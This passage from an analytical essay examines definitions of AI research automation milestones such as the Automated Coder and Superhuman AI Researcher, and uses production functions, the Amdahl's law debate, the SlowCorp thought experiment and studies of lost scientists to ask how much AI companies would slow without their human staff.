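The AI Futures Project applies the same kind of test to coders in its Automated Coder (AC) milestone. The December 2025 wording compares two versions of a leading AI company of that time, both of which keep their human researchers. In one, human coders write all the code without AI help. In the other, AI systems replace the human coders and write all the code, using up to 5% of the company's computing power. The milestone arrives when the second version makes progress as fast as the first.

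This is parity for coding alone. Say the company progresses at 100 when human coders and AI systems both write code, and at 60 with either alone. Removing either would slow it by 40%, so the company has an Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project describes an AC as able to replace a project's entire coding staff. This is true in the sense that the company could fire its human coders and go no slower than it would have gone without AI. But it would go 40% slower than it does now, so it has good reason to keep them.

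The company may also be nowhere near parity in AI research as a whole. If its researchers left along with its coders, the AI systems would have to decide what to test and interpret the results. With poor research taste, they might progress at 5. The people, without any AI, might progress at 55, so they would still be much more valuable to the company than the AI systems.

The 5% limit matters because chips used to run coding agents can't be used for experiments. A company with 1,000 coders and $10 billion of computing power a year could spend $500 million of it on replacing them, or $500,000 per coder. An AI system that needed a third of the chips to match the coders wouldn't qualify, even if its code were flawless.

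Jacob Pfau, an AI safety researcher, objected that the phrase "remove all human coders" is ambiguous. If a company has 300 full-time engineers and 700 researchers who program part of the time, removing only the 300 might do little damage because the 700 could take over their coding. The AI systems would then get credit for work that people had done. Removing all 1,000 would take away the company's research taste as well as its coders, and the test would become almost as demanding as Cotra's.

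In Pfau's own reading, the company removes everyone best described as an individual contributor to its engineering. This would remove the 300 but keep the 700 and the engineers' managers. This reading works only if the remaining researchers agree not to write code, which is hard to enforce when their ordinary work includes writing instructions that an agent turns into a program.

By April 2026, the AI Futures Project was describing the milestone differently. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, defines it as the point when a company trying to build AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is close to Cotra's restatement of parity, since both depend on which of two losses a company would choose. The new wording is much easier to explain than the December version, but it changes the test in several ways.

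One change is the date of the comparison. The December wording puts an AI system, whenever it is built, into a present-day company with a fixed staff, codebase and supply of chips. The April wording seems to compare people and AI systems at whatever company exists when the milestone arrives. By then its people may have become much worse at working without AI. Agents will have written large parts of the code, perhaps without any person reading those parts closely, and many of the engineers may never have worked without agents.

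This kind of dependence could bring the April milestone forward. If a future company's pace would fall from 100 to 10 without AI coding, the company would prefer its agents to its engineers once the agents alone could sustain a pace just above 10. That wouldn't show that the agents could match a team of human coders from 2025, who knew their own code and could work on it without assistance.

A company's preference also depends on more than speed. It might keep its engineers because it trusts them with its secrets, or because it can't hire them back if the agents fail. It might favour the agents because they are cheaper. The December wording leaves out pay and risk, and its only limit on costs is the 5% of computing power. The April wording sets no such limit, although a company would presumably consider the cost of the chips when choosing.

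Neither version is easy to observe. Nobody can install a future AI system in an AI company of December 2025, and no company has to choose between all its engineers and all its coding agents. But the December wording is better for comparing forecasts made in different years, because its standard is fixed.

### Stricter milestones on the same scale

The Automated Coder only has to match the coders a company already has. It replaced a much more demanding milestone, the "superhuman coder", which Kokotajlo and Lifland built their April 2025 forecast around. A company has a superhuman coder if it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that means 30,000 agents doing the work of 900,000 of its best coders.

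Even so, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make AI research only about five times as fast. They expected the coding itself to speed up roughly a hundredfold, but people would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. An uplift of 5 means the company would lose 80% of its pace without its AI systems, but it doesn't measure how much the company would slow down without its people.

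In the case Kokotajlo and Lifland consider most likely, elite human scientists are still directing the agents at this stage. If research would stop without those scientists, h is 100%, and a company with the equivalent of 900,000 superb coders has not reached adequacy in AI R&D. The people could progress at 20% of the combined rate without AI, so to reach parity the agents would have to exceed that rate on their own. They might do so if they had picked up enough research taste while learning to code. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one.

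Their "Superhuman AI Researcher" (SAR) must do all the work of the company's best researcher, not just the coding, again with 30 times as many agents working 30 times as fast. They estimated an uplift of 25, which puts a at 96%. The human-removal loss should be close to zero, because the AI workforce would be hundreds of times as large as the human staff and at least as skilled.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project dropped the requirements for speed and numbers from its definition of a SAR. Using 1% of the company's computing power, a SAR now had to match the research taste that a present-day staff of human researchers would have if all of them were as skilled as the best. It also had to qualify as an Automated Coder. A company with such a system has passed parity, because its AI systems alone would beat a better research staff than the one it has.

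The AI Futures Project also says that a SAR would make all human researchers obsolete, but the comparison behind this claim does not establish that. An AI system could equal a whole staff of excellent researchers and still do better with a few excellent people working beside it, as chess computers did in 2005. How obsolete the people were would depend on h, which the comparison between AI systems and people does not determine.

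Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a broader definition, which covers AI systems that can substitute for any remote R&D worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. This includes research directors if they could do their jobs from home. If such systems could replace all these workers at once without loss, h would be zero or less.

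| Milestone | People the AI systems replace | What the AI systems must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (December 2025) | Coders | Match present-day coders who work without AI |
| Superhuman coder | Coders | 30 agents for each researcher, each 30 times as fast as the best coder |
| SAR (April 2025) | Researchers and coders | The same numbers and speed, compared with the best researcher |
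| SAR (December 2025) | Researchers and coders | Match the research taste of a staff made up of equals of the best researcher, and qualify as an Automated Coder |
| Forethought's definition | All remote R&D workers | Substitute for any of them |

The word "any" allows for systems that could replace any one worker but not all of them at once. If each replacement used so many chips that a company could run only enough for a tenth of its staff, the company could replace any worker it chose but would still slow down sharply if everyone left. Forethought doesn't expect this limit to last. It argues that soon after such systems exist, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers today.

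The AI Futures Project explicitly addresses the same difficulty in a milestone that covers remote work throughout the American economy. The AI must be capable of 95% of remote jobs, but it only has to be able to do any 10% of them at once, using half of the country's computing power for AI. A definition of automated research could similarly specify what share of a company's staff its chips must be able to replace.

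Forethought's definition also leaves out work that must be done in person, such as replacing faulty hardware in a data centre. A company could have an h of zero for its research and still depend on people for every chip it used. Cotra therefore sets separate adequacy, parity and supremacy milestones for producing AI, which covers chip factories, their equipment makers and power plants.

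## Why the loss depends on how far AI systems can stand in for people

A company working normally observes how fast its people and AI systems progress together, but both losses also depend on how fast each would progress alone. Economists can estimate those two rates by setting one input to zero in a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs such as labour and chips. The estimates then depend heavily on how well one input can replace another, although this matters little when the inputs change only slightly.

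A simple production function for AI research is

progress = N^α × K

where N is the labour that people and AI systems supply between them, K is the contribution of experiment compute, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, it takes four times as much labour to double progress. Extra labour brings diminishing returns because the number of chips stays the same and because researchers working in parallel sometimes duplicate each other's work. The formula doesn't yet specify how people and AI systems combine to produce N.

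### When every task is necessary

Suppose research consists of many necessary tasks, and extra work on one can't make up for a lack of work on another. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from a nonprofit that tests AI models, bases its forecast on this assumption. When agents learn to do a task, people move to the tasks that remain. If agents can do a share f of the tasks, the staff's labour L goes into the other 1 − f, and each of those tasks gets L/(1 − f). The model assumes that agents work fast enough that people never have to wait for them.

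In a company where agents can do 99% of the tasks and α is 0.5, people who used to spread their time over a hundred tasks now spend all of it on the one task agents can't do, which gets a hundred times as much work as before. N rises a hundredfold and progress rises tenfold, so the AI-removal loss, a, is 90%. Without its people, the company couldn't do that last task, so N would be zero and research would stop. The human-removal loss, h, is therefore 100%, the same as when agents could do only 1% of the tasks.

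The share of tasks automated therefore determines a, but we can infer nothing about h from it until it reaches 100%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a catalogue in which Anthropic divided its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far it had automated each one. The average rating could rise to 95% while the company remained completely dependent on its staff. The ratings of the few least automated categories would be better evidence about h, but Anthropic published only aggregate shares.

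Thomas Kwa, who built METR's model, assumed that agents could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, which he translates into an uplift in labour of 1.33 to 2. His ranges for the other parameters imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so the uplift in progress would be at most 1.27. Even with 99% of tasks automated, it would be between 1.6 and 5.

Kwa also assumed, to be conservative, that agents approach full automation of AI research but never reach it. A company in his model can therefore never reach adequacy or parity, although most of his simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. In the AI Futures Project's model, the curve for the automation of coding levels off at 105% by default, so it passes 100% at some finite level of capability. The 105% is somewhat arbitrary, as Kwa says, but a curve that levelled off just below 100% would leave a little coding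 that only people could do. Because tasks are so hard to replace in that model, the Automated Coder would then never arrive.

In practice, agents can usually attempt a task that people do better. Suppose that when the people leave, the agents take over the last 1% of tasks but supply only a tenth of the useful work that the people did there. N falls to a tenth of its former level, and with α at 0.5 the company's progress slows by 68%. To pass Cotra's 25% test, the agents would have to supply at least 56% of what the people did on those tasks. If α were only 0.12, 9% would be enough, because labour would then have little influence on progress. A forecast of h therefore needs an estimate of how badly agents would do their worst tasks, which can't be replaced by a count of the tasks they do well.

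Tadepalli relaxes the assumption that tasks cannot make up for one another at all, and gives them an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, production needs inputs in fixed proportions. Tadepalli takes the value from an Epoch AI model of the wider economy and considers a range from 0 to 0.83. Even this limited flexibility can greatly increase uplift. When agents can do 99% of the tasks, an unlimited supply of agents could multiply the labour term by more than 130,000, compared with 100 when the elasticity is zero. The flexibility does not change h, because at any elasticity below 1, output is still zero if nobody does one of the necessary kinds of work.

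The loss can be total even when people supply little of the labour. If a company's agents can do nine times as much work as its staff, the labour term in Tadepalli's model can rise to ten times what the staff could supply alone, and it reaches that level once agents can do 90% of the tasks. People then supply only a tenth of the labour, but firing them would stop research entirely because the agents still can't do some of the tasks.

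Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task agents can complete doubles, they take over about 60% of the work that still requires people. After ten doublings, people would be doing about 0.01% of the work, but h would still be 100%. Progress in this model can nevertheless accelerate indefinitely without more staff or chips, because the agents become more efficient and the people's share of the work keeps shrinking. This happens in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. Such acceleration could therefore begin before a company had reached even adequacy.

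### When agents can partly replace people

The alternative is to treat the work of people and the work of AI systems as two inputs that can replace each other to some degree. The usual formula for this has a constant elasticity of substitution, which economists abbreviate to CES:

N = (H^ρ + M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here H is the people's labour, M is the AI systems' labour, and ρ is a number no greater than 1 that determines how well one replaces the other. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 1, the elasticity is infinite and the formula adds the two kinds of labour. If ρ is 0.5, the elasticity is 2. As ρ approaches zero, the elasticity approaches 1, and a negative ρ gives an elasticity below 1.

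Let w be the AI systems' share of the labour term, M^ρ / (H^ρ + M^ρ). When the people leave, N drops to M, which is w^(1/ρ) times its former level. Progress depends on N^α, so for any ρ above zero

h = 1 − w^(α/ρ)

and by the same reasoning a = 1 − (1 − w)^(α/ρ). When ρ is zero or negative, N falls to zero if either kind of labour does, and both losses are 100%.

Suppose people and AI systems have equal shares of a company's labour term, so w is 0.5, and α is also 0.5. If they are perfect substitutes, removing the people halves the labour, and the company loses 29% of its pace. If ρ is 0.5, it loses 50%. In both cases a equals h, so the company is exactly at the threshold of parity. In this formula, a company reaches parity when w passes one half, whatever α and ρ are.

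| ρ | Elasticity | h when w = 0.5 | AI labour needed to bring h down to 25%, as a multiple of human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 29% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 9 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 75% | about 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 97% | about 2 trillion |

The last column measures human and AI labour in units that would count equally at parity. It shows why two forecasters who agree on when parity will arrive can disagree widely about when full automation will. If agents are good substitutes for people, a company at parity needs about 30% more AI labour to pass Cotra's 25% test. If ρ is 0.25, it needs 1,700 times as much, and if ρ is 0.1, no plausible number of agents will be enough. The company would then need better agents, similar enough to people to raise ρ.

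A ρ of 1 is convenient but hard to believe. Tadepalli points out that if research labour could simply be added up, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same objection applies to adding up the work of AI agents.

To compute h we also need w, which we may be able to estimate from spending data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the rule that when a company spends its budget as efficiently as it can, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. For the labour term, this means w is the agents' share of combined spending on agents and salaries. If a researcher costs OpenAI $3,000 a day and uses the median $600 of agent time, w is about 17%. With α at 0.5,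 the loss would be 59% if agents and people were perfect substitutes and 83% if ρ were 0.5.

I would not use those percentages, even as rough estimates, because the rule assumes that the company has had time to settle on the best mix. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of research compute going to its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no data on what share of their total R&D costs AI companies spend on agents for research.

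### Why the two losses don't add up to 100%

If people and AI systems each made a separate contribution to progress, h would be the human share and a the AI share, and the two would sum to 100%. In the CES formula, h and a sum to 100% only when α equals ρ. The sum is higher when α is larger than ρ and lower when α is smaller.

With w and α both at 0.5 and ρ at 1, removing either group slows research by 29%, and the two losses total 59% when added before rounding. Either group alone could sustain 71% of the combined pace because adding the second group brings diminishing returns. With ρ at 0.25, each loss is 75%. The total is then 150%, because much of the progress requires both groups and is counted in both losses. The losses shrink as α falls and grow as ρ falls.

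For this reason, "the human share of progress" has no unique value. Suppose people alone would progress at a rate of 50, AI systems alone at 0, and the two together at 100. Removing the people would reduce progress by 100%, so one could credit them with all of it. Removing the AI systems would reduce it by 50%, so one could equally well credit the people with the remaining half.

The Shapley value, a compromise from game theory, averages what each party adds over the orders in which the parties could have arrived. If the people come first, they add 50 and the AI systems then add another 50. If the AI systems come first, they add nothing and the people then add 100. On average, the people add 75 and the AI systems 25. These numbers do sum to 100, and they may be a fair way to divide the credit, or a bonus, but they don't predict what would happen if anyone left. A second company, where people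 alone progress at 75 and AI systems alone at 25, has the same Shapley values. Removing its people would slow progress by 75%, while removing the first company's people would stop it entirely. So knowing that people account for three-quarters of AI progress isn't enough to tell whether research would continue without them.

### The dispute over Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, a process becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast if a share f of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before. Kwa uses the same expression for labour in METR's model.

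In 2025, the software engineer Steve Newman applied the rule to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress. His essay, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, starts from the scenario's own estimates that people without AI help or more computing power would take about 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human researcher, and about 95 more to reach an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The scenario compresses this into a few years by assuming that AI makes research 25 times as fast at first, then 250 and eventually 2,000 times as fast.

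Newman thought speedups of that size required AI to accelerate practically every detail of the work. Besides running experiments, people at AI companies clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. In the discussion below the essay, he gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. AI is vastly superhuman at 150 of them, moderately superhuman at 40, and about as good as people or worse at the other 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times as fast.

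The scenario's forecasters answered an earlier version of this objection with the example of an AI system that doesn't speed up the running of experiments but is extremely good at choosing them. Such a system could more than double the rate of progress because researchers would learn more from each experiment, even though Amdahl's law seems to limit the gain to a factor of two if running experiments takes half of their time. Research taste multiplies the value of the other work rather than acting as one more separate task. Newman accepted that this could happen with two factors but doubted that every bottleneck among so many different activities would be so easy to get around.

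Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied with a case from pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no computing power. He expected mathematics to progress more than a thousand times as fast if a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians worked at a thousand times human speed. The variety of tasks in mathematical research would not matter, because the copies could do all of them. The same is true, by definition, of a superhuman AI researcher. Even if it were no better than people at Newman's last 10 activities, it would do them 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000.

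Newman granted most of this. He said he had misunderstood how broad the milestones were, and that his doubts were about how long it would take to build such systems. He still expected a period in which AI systems are bad at some activities, so that even a large number of fast agents would be worth little if they chose poor experiments. Greenblatt thought the scenario's speedups were too high and its estimates of how long the work would take people without AI were somewhat too long. On balance, he expected slower progress than the scenario describes.

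The argument was about uplift, so Newman could group activities where AI matches people with activities where it is worse. Measuring h requires separating them. If agents are exactly as good as people at the last 10 activities, and there are enough agents to take them over, firing the staff barely slows research, but if agents can't do those activities at all, firing the staff stops it. Amdahl's law gives a maximum speedup of 100 in both cases. Greenblatt's reply depends on the definition of a superhuman AI researcher, which leaves no activity that only people can do. A company that tried the experiment with the agents of 2026 would have no such guarantee.

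### Labour and chips

Greenblatt argued that any lasting limit would have to come from computing power. He guessed that much better research taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. As a rough indication, he put the median employee of an AI company at about ten times worse than the best at using compute. If he is right, good labour can largely replace chips. The elasticity between labour and compute is different from the one between people and AI systems, but it also affects h, because it determines how much a shortage of any kind of labour slows research.

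Suppose a company's chips can run at most 1,000 worthwhile experiments a month, however good its researchers are. People and agents together could design and analyse 3,000. If agents alone could handle 1,500, firing the staff wouldn't slow research, because the chips would still be fully occupied. If agents could handle only 300, research would slow by 70%. When labour can't replace chips, the loss depends on which of the two was in short supply to begin with.

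In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity from what AI companies bought. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests compute can do some of the employees' work. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, Whitfill and Wu compared each company's ratio of compute to staff with the relative price of the two. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes.

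They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need a certain number of experiments near the size of the latest model, however much compute that takes, because smaller experiments may teach them nothing about the best models. Such experiments became more expensive over the decade as models grew, even though compute became cheaper. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is worthless without more experiments.

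The data don't show which version is right. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used one-third as much for research as for training in every year, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of experiments near the size of the latest model never changes, so the data contain no variation in the input whose importance the second version is meant to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error that large in the assumed ratio wouldn't bias the elasticity if it were the same every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

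Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's earlier statement that "there's no good estimate of this key parameter that we know about". Epoch AI leaned towards a low elasticity because inputs in other parts of the economy often depend on each other.

Forecasters have had to choose a value for the elasticity. METR's model uses exactly 1, while the AI Futures Project's median, as Kwa reports it, is 0.87 (ρ = −0.15). When Kwa asked why the group didn't use 1, the reply was that infinite compute with a fixed amount of labour would then give infinite progress, which seemed implausible. Kwa found this less implausible and added that the choice hardly affects his forecasts, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period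 they cover.

The following table shows the share of its former pace that a company keeps after its people leave, when agents supply only part of the previous total labour. It compares four elasticities, with labour and compute starting at equal weight.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Agents supply a tenth | Agents supply a hundredth | Agents supply nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, first version) | 46% | 35% | 32% |
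| 1 (METR) | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.87 (AI Futures Project) | 29% | 7% | 0% |
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu, second version) | 10% | 1% | 0% |

Kwa is right that the difference between 1 and 0.87 is small, but the difference between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is large. If the agents can supply a tenth of the labour, h is 54% under one estimate and 90% under the other. The top right-hand figure also implies, implausibly, that a company with chips but no people or agents would keep a third of its pace. An elasticity estimated from companies that all had plenty of researchers may describe those companies well and still give nonsense when labour is close to zero, as it would be after removing the researchers if agents turn out to be poor replacements.

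Forethought argues that companies could get around a shortage of experiment compute, since better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need and could go on doing so. This helps if small experiments are enough, because a company can then run more of them whenever its software improves. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't help if experiments have to be near the size of the latest model, because the algorithms improve the final training run and the experiment in the same proportion. The company gets better models from both, but its chips can run no more experiments of that size than before.

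Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute by giving teams random amounts of each. They admit that this would be expensive and propose the cheap alternative of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers could rule out an elasticity near zero, since doubling only the researchers would then achieve almost nothing. They would be much less useful for distinguishing between higher elasticities. If labour and compute have equal weight, doubling the researchers raises progress by 41% at an elasticity of 1 and by 50% if the two are perfect substitutes. No manager could tell a 41% gain from a 50% gain, although removing all the labour would reduce progress by 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

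Even with a perfect estimate of this elasticity, we still wouldn't know how well agents replace people. Whitfill and Wu assume that a future AI system will be a perfect substitute for a human researcher. In METR's model, agents cannot replace people at all on tasks they haven't yet learned, and Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to measure what they get for money spent on agents, on people, and on teams of both. These three rates determine h and a, so a company that measured them could find either loss without a production function.

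## What happens when only part of the research staff is lost

No leading AI company has lost all its researchers at once. But scientists die, governments dismiss them, and forecasters can imagine companies with fewer or slower staff than usual. We can learn from these cases how much a group suffers when it loses some members and the rest carry on, but it is much harder to infer what would happen to a company with no researchers left.

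### A company with very slow researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary AI companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future, SlowCorp has a smaller and weaker staff with very little time, and AutomatedCorp has AI systems as its researchers. Each company gets the same total computing, equal to 10 million H100s (Nvidia AI chips) running for a year.

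| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading company | The mix at a leading company that has hired rapidly | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The different working times represent different speeds of thought. SlowCorp's people work at a fiftieth of normal speed, and AutomatedCorp's AI researchers work at fifty times normal speed. Companies with less working time have more chips, which keeps the total computing equal. Readers are supposed to ignore practical side effects, such as whether anyone could spread a training run over 500 million chips.

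Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He argues that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Both steps multiply the available time by fifty and improve the staff, but the first multiplies the number of researchers by only five and the second by fifty. If the first step makes progress ten times as large, the second should do at least roughly the same, and Greenblatt's best guess for it is 20 times. Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to be only slightly faster than NormalCorp has to explain why slowing researchers down would hurt progress so much more than speeding them up would help it.

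AutomatedCorp is assumed not to need people. The factor of 20 is therefore an uplift, corresponding to an AI-removal loss (a) of 95%. It doesn't help us estimate h for a company whose agents still do some of the work badly.

SlowCorp is more relevant to the human-removal loss. Its staff supply 800 weeks of work, or about 15 years, which is 99.6% less than the 4,000 years at NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that it might still make a tenth of the normal progress. An hour of work at SlowCorp could then be worth about 25 times as much as an average hour at NormalCorp, presumably because such a small staff would do only the most important things. If those last hours were also lost, and no AI system could replace them, the remaining tenth of progress would be lost too.

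Greenblatt lists several reasons why the two steps might differ. One is that adding staff brings diminishing returns, which he allows for by making the second increase ten times as large as the first. If progress grows with the number of staff to the power 0.7 in the first step and only 0.3 in the second, each increase alone roughly triples progress. A week is also awkwardly short for people, who need time to remember where they were and get started. He suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate, and thinks the step from a week to a year probably matters more than the step from a year to fifty years. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, whereas AutomatedCorp mainly gains more people of a quality that NormalCorp already has in small numbers.

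Greenblatt also assumes that the AI researchers think differently enough from one another to find the best ideas. A reader doubted this in the comments, suggesting that 1,000 research groups might produce the same 20 insights fifty times over. The reader thought a tenfold speedup was more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt replied that even with a harsh penalty for working in parallel, having fifty times as many workers would be equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed, and that the workers would also still be thinking fifty times as fast.

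### Whether more labour helps as much as less labour hurts

A more basic objection, from economics, is that losing labour can slow progress more than adding labour speeds it up. A farmer with a hundredth of the water will grow far less wheat, but a hundred times more water on the same land won't help much. An AI company may be in a similar position if it has balanced its spending so that another dollar for salaries yields roughly as much progress as another dollar for chips. SlowCorp would then be short of labour and AutomatedCorp short of chips. Forethought illustrates this kind of bottleneck with a formula in which no amount of extra labour can make progress more than 32 times as fast if compute stays fixed. Cutting labour to a hundredth slows progress by a factor of 17, but multiplying labour by a hundred speeds it up only by a factor of 6.

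Greenblatt doubts that AI companies are at such a special point. The compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, and research kept advancing. If labour and chips had to stay in a narrow balance, he argues, one or the other should have become a severe bottleneck. Companies also can't hire people who think much faster, however much they pay, so researchers' present speed reflects the limits of human brains rather than what would be best for the work.

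He adds a thought experiment about aliens who think fifty times more slowly than we do, whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones, and who have about as much computing power as we do. To them, NormalCorp would be as remarkable as AutomatedCorp is to us. They could use the argument about wheat to conclude that faster researchers would hardly help them. They would be wrong if SlowCorp is ten times worse than NormalCorp. Unless we know something about our position that they don't know about theirs, we should expect the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp to be about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.

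The argument about aliens is a good reply to someone who simply assumes that present staffing is ideal, but Greenblatt accepts that it is less effective against someone with specific evidence that research is short of chips. A reader objected to his argument from history that research may need experiments close to the size of the largest models, the possibility behind Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. The supply of such experiments may hardly have grown, so the ten-million-fold increase in compute would be weak evidence of what happens when labour becomes plentiful but these experiments remain scarce. Greenblatt thought it implausible that researchers would learn so little from smaller experiments, but he called his views on this tentative.

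Another reader pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and that nobody has developed methods for working with so many. If SlowCorp suddenly appeared in today's industry, it would probably "flounder and die immediately". If researchers had always been this slow, companies would have automated much more of the routine model tuning and learned to finish the largest training runs in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, though the reader had no idea by how much. Part of the tenfold handicap therefore comes from the sudden change in conditions, and that part gives us no reason to expect a matching gain at AutomatedCorp. A company that fired its staff without warning would also suffer from such a sudden change.

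### Dismissals and bombs at German universities

Some research staffs have been partly lost in the past, but all of these cases predate AI agents. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) studies two events that hit German universities from outside. The Nazi government dismissed some of their scientists, and bombs destroyed some of their facilities during the Second World War. Studying these events shows more about how much research depends on people than just comparing universities with large and small staffs, because a successful university attracts both good scientists and money for buildings.

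In the short run, a 10% loss of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), while a 10% loss of physical capital reduced it by 0.05. Output recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals persisted in the long run. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than other dismissals, which Waldinger attributes to the stars' importance in attracting other successful scientists.

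This suggests that if the people a research group lost were the reason good people wanted to join, the group can fill its vacancies and still not recover. The same could happen to an AI company that lost its most admired researchers to a rival. But in Cotra's removal question, the company can't hire anyone, so its ability to attract people wouldn't matter.

The bombed buildings are a poor equivalent of chips, because AI research consists largely of running experiments on chips, and a company that lost them all would have almost nothing to work with. The comparison between buildings and scientists therefore doesn't show that AI companies depend more on people than on compute. We also can't convert the effect of the dismissals into a value of h. A fall of 0.2 standard deviations could be a large or a small percentage of output, depending on how much output varies. Multiplying the effect by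 ten to represent the loss of all scientists gives a fall of 2 standard deviations, but a university without scientists publishes nothing, and a fall to zero could be more or less than 2 standard deviations.

### When leading scientists die

The deaths of individual scientists show more precisely who suffers and for how long. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They excluded another 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. On average, the 112 scientists died at 57 and had published 139 papers.

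Using a register of American medical schools, they identified 5,267 of the stars' coauthors and tracked their publications, giving more weight to papers in journals whose articles are cited more often. For 96% of the coauthors, they also found a comparable scientist whose eminent collaborator had not died. The two groups were at similar career stages and had published at similar rates before the death. The difference in their publication rates afterwards is an estimate of how much the death reduced the coauthors' output.

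Coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The decline grew over time and became statistically significant only after three or four years. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors take a while to use up a star's last ideas, and may not feel the effect until they next apply for a grant. AI research moves faster than medical research, so the delay at an AI company might be shorter. Even so, a company could lose its best researchers and notice little during the first year.

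Most of these coauthors were not working with the star when the star died. Their last joint paper was more than nine years old on average, so interrupted projects are unlikely to explain most of the loss. Those who had written ten or more papers with the star partly made up for the death by publishing about 6% more without the star, although this estimate is imprecise. Coauthors whose work was close to the star's in subject lost more than others, while those whose star had connections to the committees that award research grants did not lose more. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

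The effect on a whole field was quite different. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, including some who had been ill for a long time. For each paper from a scientist's own laboratory in the five years before the death, they used software to find other articles on the same subject and treated these as a subfield. They compared these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive, and followed them for at least three years after each death.

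After a star scientist died, the star's former coauthors published less in the subfield, but other scientists published markedly more. Excluding the star's own papers, output in these subfields grew relative to those that had not lost a star, and outsiders accounted for all of the growth. These newcomers drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star while he or she was alive.

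Whether a death appears to slow research therefore depends on whether we count the coauthors' work or the whole subfield's. Similarly, if one AI company loses its leading researchers, its own progress might suffer while rivals or newcomers pursue ideas that those researchers had discouraged. But Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams. Leading AI companies probably resemble particle physics more than the small subfields of medicine in this respect.

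### From some of the staff to all of it

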